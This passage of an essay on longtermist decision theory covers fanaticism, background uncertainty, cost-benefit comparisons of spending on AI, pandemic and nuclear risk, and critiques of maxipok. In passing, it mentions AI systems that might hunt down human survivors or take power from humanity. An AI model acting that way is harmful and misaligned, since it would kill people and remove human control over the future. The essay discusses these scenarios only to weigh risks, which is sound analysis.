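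To escape the circle, she would have to deny that every outcome can be improved, or that a better outcome for sure is preferable to a worse one for sure. Both denials are harder to believe than fanaticism. She could instead accept circular preferences. If she ignores only probability shifts of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, the circle has at least ten billion steps, so nobody is likely to exploit it. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a very serious problem. The argument also explains why tail discounting and ordinary bounded utility have surprising implications. Neither produces circles, so under each, a tiny shift in probability must sometimes decide which option is better.

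### What rationality leaves open

Tarsney's middle position rejects complete anti-fanaticism because of these circles, and complete fanaticism because of the St Petersburg game. A person may still maximise a bounded utility with any ceiling, or have no settled preference between some safe bets and some long shots.

One of his cases supports the idea that people may reasonably care about more than the average result. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two spacecraft. Design 1 works only if one physical theory is true, and Design 2 works only if an equally likely rival theory is true. Under the first theory, the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while under the second, humanity is probably alone.

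Both designs give everyone the same prospects, and each gives humanity an even chance of surviving. But Design 2 makes it very likely that intelligent life will survive somewhere, while Design 1 might leave none in the universe. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, even if it requires a small extra tax on everyone alive. Someone who prefers it cares about the chance that the world turns out well enough, as people who refuse long shots often do.

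Unsettled preferences can also lead to losses. A donor with no preference between malaria nets and a long shot might swap a $3,500 gift of nets for the long shot, and later swap the long shot for a $3,400 gift of nets. She has lost $100 worth of nets without acting against any preference. To prevent this, Tarsney requires that if she gives up the larger gift for the long shot, she must intend not to take the smaller gift later. Her choices then gradually settle the preferences she had left open.

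This freedom could leave a donor with little guidance, but Tarsney argues that the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world will often settle the choice.

### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, compares the donor to a young woman choosing a pension fund. She cares about her total wealth when she retires, which also depends on other assets whose future worth she doesn't know. A donor who cares about the total value in the world is in the same position, because regardless of what she does, the world contains an unknown amount of value in the lives of past people, animals and perhaps distant aliens. Tarsney calls uncertainty about this value background uncertainty.

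It seems irrelevant, because it is the same whichever option she picks. To see why it matters, suppose the rest of the world contains between one and a million happy lives, with every number equally likely. She can add one life for sure, or take a 1 per cent chance of adding 10,000. Consider her chance of bringing the total to at least 500,000:

- The sure life makes the difference only if the rest of the world is exactly one life short, which has a chance of one in a million.
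- The gamble makes the difference if the rest of the world is up to 10,000 lives short, a chance of one in 100, and the gamble also pays off, another one in 100. Together that is one in 10,000.

The gamble is 100 times as likely as the sure life to make the difference, which is also the ratio of their expected values. It does better for every total except roughly the lowest hundred, where the sure life helps more because this imaginary world has a sharp lower limit. If very high and very low totals instead become rare gradually, and the uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is more likely than the sure life to reach any given total. It then stochastically dominates the sure life, so it is better even for someone who doesn't accept expected value as a rule.

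There is a limit to this. Suppose the gamble has only a one-in-a-billion chance of paying off. However large the prize, it can't make the difference more than one time in a billion, while the sure life still does so one time in a million. For an enormous prize, the gamble therefore dominates only if its chance of success is above roughly this threshold:

threshold = sure gain ÷ spread of the background uncertainty

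Tarsney measures the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the value in the world that the choice doesn't affect. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, and that number is uncertain by billions. There have been vastly more animals, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Tarsney counts the average vertebrate as at least one ten-thousandth of a human and cautiously estimates the spread at the value of 10¹⁴ human lives. The probability threshold for giving up one life is then 10⁻¹⁴.

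### What $3,500 can buy

A gift of $3,500 to the best public health programmes saves about one life. Tarsney compares this with spending the same amount on extinction risk, using his own cautious estimate of its effect and Todd's more optimistic one. Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee an enormous future, so he multiplies each chance by one in a hundred, which he considers a pessimistic figure:

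| | Cautious estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance that it also secures an enormous future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Compared with the threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ | One-seventh of it | 350 times it |

The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour extinction risk, because a donor who gives Todd's estimate even a 1 per cent credence has a chance of at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is only three and a half times the threshold, a thin margin for inputs this rough.

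The result also depends heavily on counting animals. If only human lives counted and the spread were ten billion lives, the threshold would be 10⁻¹⁰, and even Todd's estimate would be nearly 30 times too small.

The formula also requires the background uncertainty to be independent of how the donor's choice turns out, which may be false. Someone unsure which kinds of mind are conscious is unsure about the value of both past animals and a future full of digital minds, so the two uncertainties are correlated. The formula then needs adjusting, and nobody has shown by how much.

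Even if all the conditions hold, dominance doesn't justify every sacrifice for humanity's survival. There is always a tiny chance that a person is carrying a new pathogen that will end humanity if she passes it on. Because the stakes are astronomical, an expected-value maximiser might have to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney expects the reduction in risk to be so small compared with the sacrifice that it falls below the threshold, in which case the person may reasonably go out to dinner.

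The donor choosing between one life and a reduction of 10⁻¹⁰ is well above the threshold, by a factor of 10,000. With a background spread of 10¹⁴ lives and the right kind of tails, the reduction stochastically dominates the life. This changes the verdict of some rules but not others. The table assumes that the donor ignores probabilities below one in a million:

| Rule | Choice without background uncertainty | Choice with it |
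|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Reduction | Reduction |
| Ignoring improbable outcomes | Reduction | Depends on how she groups outcomes |
| Ignoring improbable states | One life | One life |
| Tail discounting | Reduction | Reduction |
| Difference-making discounting | One life | One life |
| Bounded utility | Reduction, unless the curve is very steep | Reduction |
| Quantile discounting | One life | Reduction |

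Background uncertainty makes quantile discounting favor the reduction, because it spreads the reduction's small advantage over every percentile. Difference-making discounting still doesn't favor it, because the donor subtracts everything she can't affect before comparing her options. Barrett accepts that this rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance, and defends it by the principle that the donor's choice should depend only on the differences she could make, whatever the rest of the world is like. Stochastic dominance and this principle conflict even for fanatics, so everyone has to give up one of them.

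Barrett would therefore let the donor save the one life, although reducing existential risk would give the world a better chance of reaching any given level of value. That choice is reasonable for someone who wants her own gift to achieve something, but much harder to defend for someone who wants the world to go as well as possible. The case for longtermism appeals mainly to people with the second aim.

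## From expected value to priorities

A donor who has decided to help prevent extinction still has to choose which threat to address. The size of the future hardly helps her choose, because she would save the same future from an asteroid as from an AI. The ranking of threats is the same whether that future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². The ranking depends on how likely each threat is to end humanity and how far her money would lower that probability.

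### Why AI comes first

Of the specific threats in Ord's table, AI poses the highest risk this century, at 10 per cent, followed by engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives a reason for the gap. Humanity could probably survive even a shock that killed most people, but an AI that found humans in its way might go after the survivors too.

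Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord's 10 per cent combines a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who is now sure that it will arrive by then and keeps Ord's second figure should put the risk at 20 per cent. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's criticism of the argument from power-seeking should lower the second figure instead.

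A large risk may still be a poor place to spend money if nothing can be done about it or if plenty of people are already working on it. A common rule for comparing causes therefore multiplies three factors:

good done by an extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, and it is larger when current spending is low.

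Shulman and Thornley give figures for comparing AI with engineered pandemics. Around 2020, the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, while the United States alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity. Suppose that 1 per cent more spending, kept up for a century, would remove one ten-thousandth of either risk. That assumption is only for illustration. An extra $1 million a year would then have these effects:

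| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: existential risk this century | 10% | 3% |
| Spending per year | $100 million | $3 billion |
| Neglectedness: increase from $1 million more | 1% | 0.033% |
| Tractability: share of the risk removed by a 1% increase | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The money does 100 times as much good if it goes to AI. Scale accounts for a factor of about 3 and neglectedness for a factor of 30, so most of the difference comes from how little people were spending on AI.

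That lead depends on uncertain assumptions. Hutchinson notes that more people now work on AI safety. If spending on it has grown tenfold, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. Shulman and Thornley say that much of the biosecurity money is ill-suited to the most extreme threats. If only a tenth of it counts, the ratio falls to 1 and the two causes tie. The assumption that the causes are equally tractable is even weaker, since nobody has measured the tractability of either.

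A cause may also be neglected because it is hopeless. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer a different explanation for the neglect of extinction risk. In their economic model, the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy the results of any investment. The greater the danger, the less reason they have to spend money avoiding it. If this is right, low spending is poor evidence that spending would be useless.

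Scale also depends on what the donor counts. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Nuclear war is therefore a hundredth as large a problem as AI for a donor concerned with humanity's long-term potential, and perhaps half as large for one concerned with billions of deaths.

### Counting only people alive now

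Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments should not base policy on the value of the far future. Many voters don't accept that it would be a vast moral loss if future generations never existed. Basing policy on that value would also go too far, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minute reductions in existential risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on reducing this risk than governments do now.

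A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

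The programme they propose includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value follows in three steps:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens. Among 330 million Americans, the programme saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
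2. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost.

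The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match the available evidence, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious inputs, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below 0.06 points, or below 0.08 points if only people alive today count. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

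The pandemic measures have firmer support because they don't depend on forecasts of anything unprecedented. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, lowering its annual probability from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, and the proposed measures cost less than that.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures already pass the ordinary test, and each one adopted leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so that the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either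 measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever was adopted second would remove only a quarter of a point.

The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, which would do little for most people alive now. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year for future generations, that would fund $1.65 billion of such projects annually. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to pay for refuges, and to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens will support.

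### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts from the usual American figure of $10 million per life. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of people.

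His main model assumes a single 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective.

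Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones concluded the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

But the main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, so the cost is four times the benefit. Jones seems to have measured the value of life in years of income but counted ten years of spending as only one year's. Correcting this has the same effect in his equations as dividing the risk by ten, so optimal spending at a 1 per cent risk falls to zero. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP is optimal at a 10 per cent risk, and the 8.3 per cent that Jones gives for a risk of half a per cent is optimal at a 5 per cent risk.

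Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent can therefore still accept Jones's broad conclusion. But his claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough holds only if spending works better than he assumes. Shulman and Thornley assume that it works much better. Their programme reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for $400 billion, while Jones's would cost nearly $15 trillion for the same reduction.

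Counting only living people can also favour taking risks with AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth is worth a risk of extinction only if people still gain a lot from extra income as they get richer, or if they expect AI to greatly lengthen their lives. Bostrom's calculation for existing people gives a similar result. The break-even risk is 97 per cent if superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, but 33 per cent if it raises it only to 60. So the interests of living people may support spending heavily on safety without supporting a long delay.

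### Survival and the quality of the future

Someone who does care about the far future may have better options than preventing extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of making an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable.

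If the future without it is worth 100, the change in expected value has two parts. The first is the gain in the chance of survival, and the second is the loss of value if humanity survives:

(0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4

Maxipok favours the world government because the rule is based only on the first part. It would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and nothing people did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy.

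One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. The reply is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also settle different star systems and use them well or badly, in which case the future could have any value from almost none to nearly the maximum.

Their argument also requires such differences to last. They argue that advanced AI could make this possible by enforcing a constitution indefinitely, copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals. They think that some permanent settlement of values or power is at least as likely this century as extinction. They conclude that longtermists should work on any event in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, including the design of global institutions and the rights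 of digital minds. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, stresses that this doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter argued that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a case where it fails doesn't refute it, and that critics would have to show that people do better by following some other rule. The commenter also suspected that most permanent settlements that miss the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok tells people to prevent. Another commenter said that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern it.

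Hutchinson suspects that the effects of almost everything people do fade over centuries, whereas extinction is plainly permanent, though she concedes that preventing it may only postpone it. MacAskill replied that even if AI took power from humanity, it would probably settle space and the human species would probably survive. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at below 1 per cent, and the chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at above 50 per cent. On this view, AI safety is mostly about who controls the future rather than whether Earth-originating life survives.

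These are one philosopher's credences, and he accepts that the chance of *predictably* improving the future is lower. The world-government example shows that survival can't be the only thing that matters, but not that anyone can identify a better constitution for the next billion years. Cluelessness is a more serious problem here than it is for asteroid telescopes.

### "Mere ripples"

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed disasters such as the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He wrote that these were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He argued that people learned to manage risk through disasters that humanity survived, which prepares them poorly for one it wouldn't survive.

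Critics find this reasoning callous and fear what it could excuse. They imagine a person choosing between two buttons. The first saves a billion people from electrocution, and the second lowers existential risk very slightly. By Bostrom's arithmetic for simulated minds, the second button is far better even if it lowers the risk by only 10⁻²⁰.

A commenter on *Is existential risk a useless category?* answers the charge of callousness by arguing that a loss can be negligible *compared with* a much larger one without being negligible in itself. Someone can say that one person's suffering is a tiny fraction of all the suffering in a decade and still care about it deeply. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's attitude, but it doesn't settle which button to press.

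A second answer is that side constraints limit what people may do to others, even for the sake of a better outcome. Under these constraints, nobody may kill a billion people to make extinction slightly less likely, however many future lives are at stake. But a ban on killing doesn't rule out pressing the second button, which kills nobody and instead lets people die whom the first button would have saved. Side constraints therefore protect people much better from harm than from neglect. Ruling out neglect also requires duties to help people in present danger, strong enough that large numbers elsewhere can't always override them.

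Funders can avoid neglecting a worldview's priorities by dividing their money between worldviews, meaning broad sets of moral and factual assumptions. Suppose a foundation gives equal credence to a worldview on which all future lives count and one on which only living people do. If it weighted the stakes on each worldview by its credence in that worldview, the future would get everything, even if its credence in the first were only 1 per cent. The foundation can instead give each worldview half the budget and spend each half as well as possible by that worldview's standards. The former Open Philanthropy calls its version of this approach "worldview diversification".

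Dividing money among worldviews roughly in proportion to their credence deliberately gives up maximising expected value across them, so it needs a defence. MacAskill and Assadi supply part of one: philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and some methods let whichever theory assigns the highest stakes dominate all the others. The shares remain a matter of judgement, but a worldview with a credence of 1 per cent would get something like 1 per cent of the money, and people alive now would not lose their share whenever someone raised the estimate of future lives.

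### Some attention, a large share or everything

The claim that extinction threats deserve some attention requires the fewest assumptions. If Shulman and Thornley are roughly right about how much their proposed programme would reduce the risk, governments should pay for it even if future people have no moral weight.

The claim that they deserve a large share of *altruistic* effort needs more support. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so a $400 billion programme costs $80,000 per life. That is far below the $7 million at which a government might value a life. But a donor who can save a life for $3,500 through public health does about 23 times as much good that way, if only people alive now count. At Shulman and Thornley's best guess, a reduction of half a percentage point, the cost is still $16,000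 per life.

Counting future lives could close the gap. At $80,000 per life, each catastrophe prevented would also have to save an average of about 110 billion future lives, equivalent to eleven centuries at ten billion people per century. Thorstad's model with a constant 20 per cent risk per century gives only four centuries. A 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁶ future lives would be far more than enough. A donor might also close the gap by finding a project that does much more per dollar than the programme as a whole.

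The claim that preventing extinction takes priority over everything else is the hardest to defend. Diminishing returns weaken it a little. In the comparison of AI with pandemics, raising spending on AI from $100 million to $10 billion a year would eliminate AI's advantage. But even at that level of spending, an extra dollar for AI would lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁵. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, that saves ten lives in expectation, more than a dollar spent on public health could save. Someone who counts all those lives in full and always maximises expected value would therefore keep giving to extinction work long after the best opportunities had gone. To stop earlier, she has to give some weight to other moral views, or accept a limit on what people alive today owe to future people.
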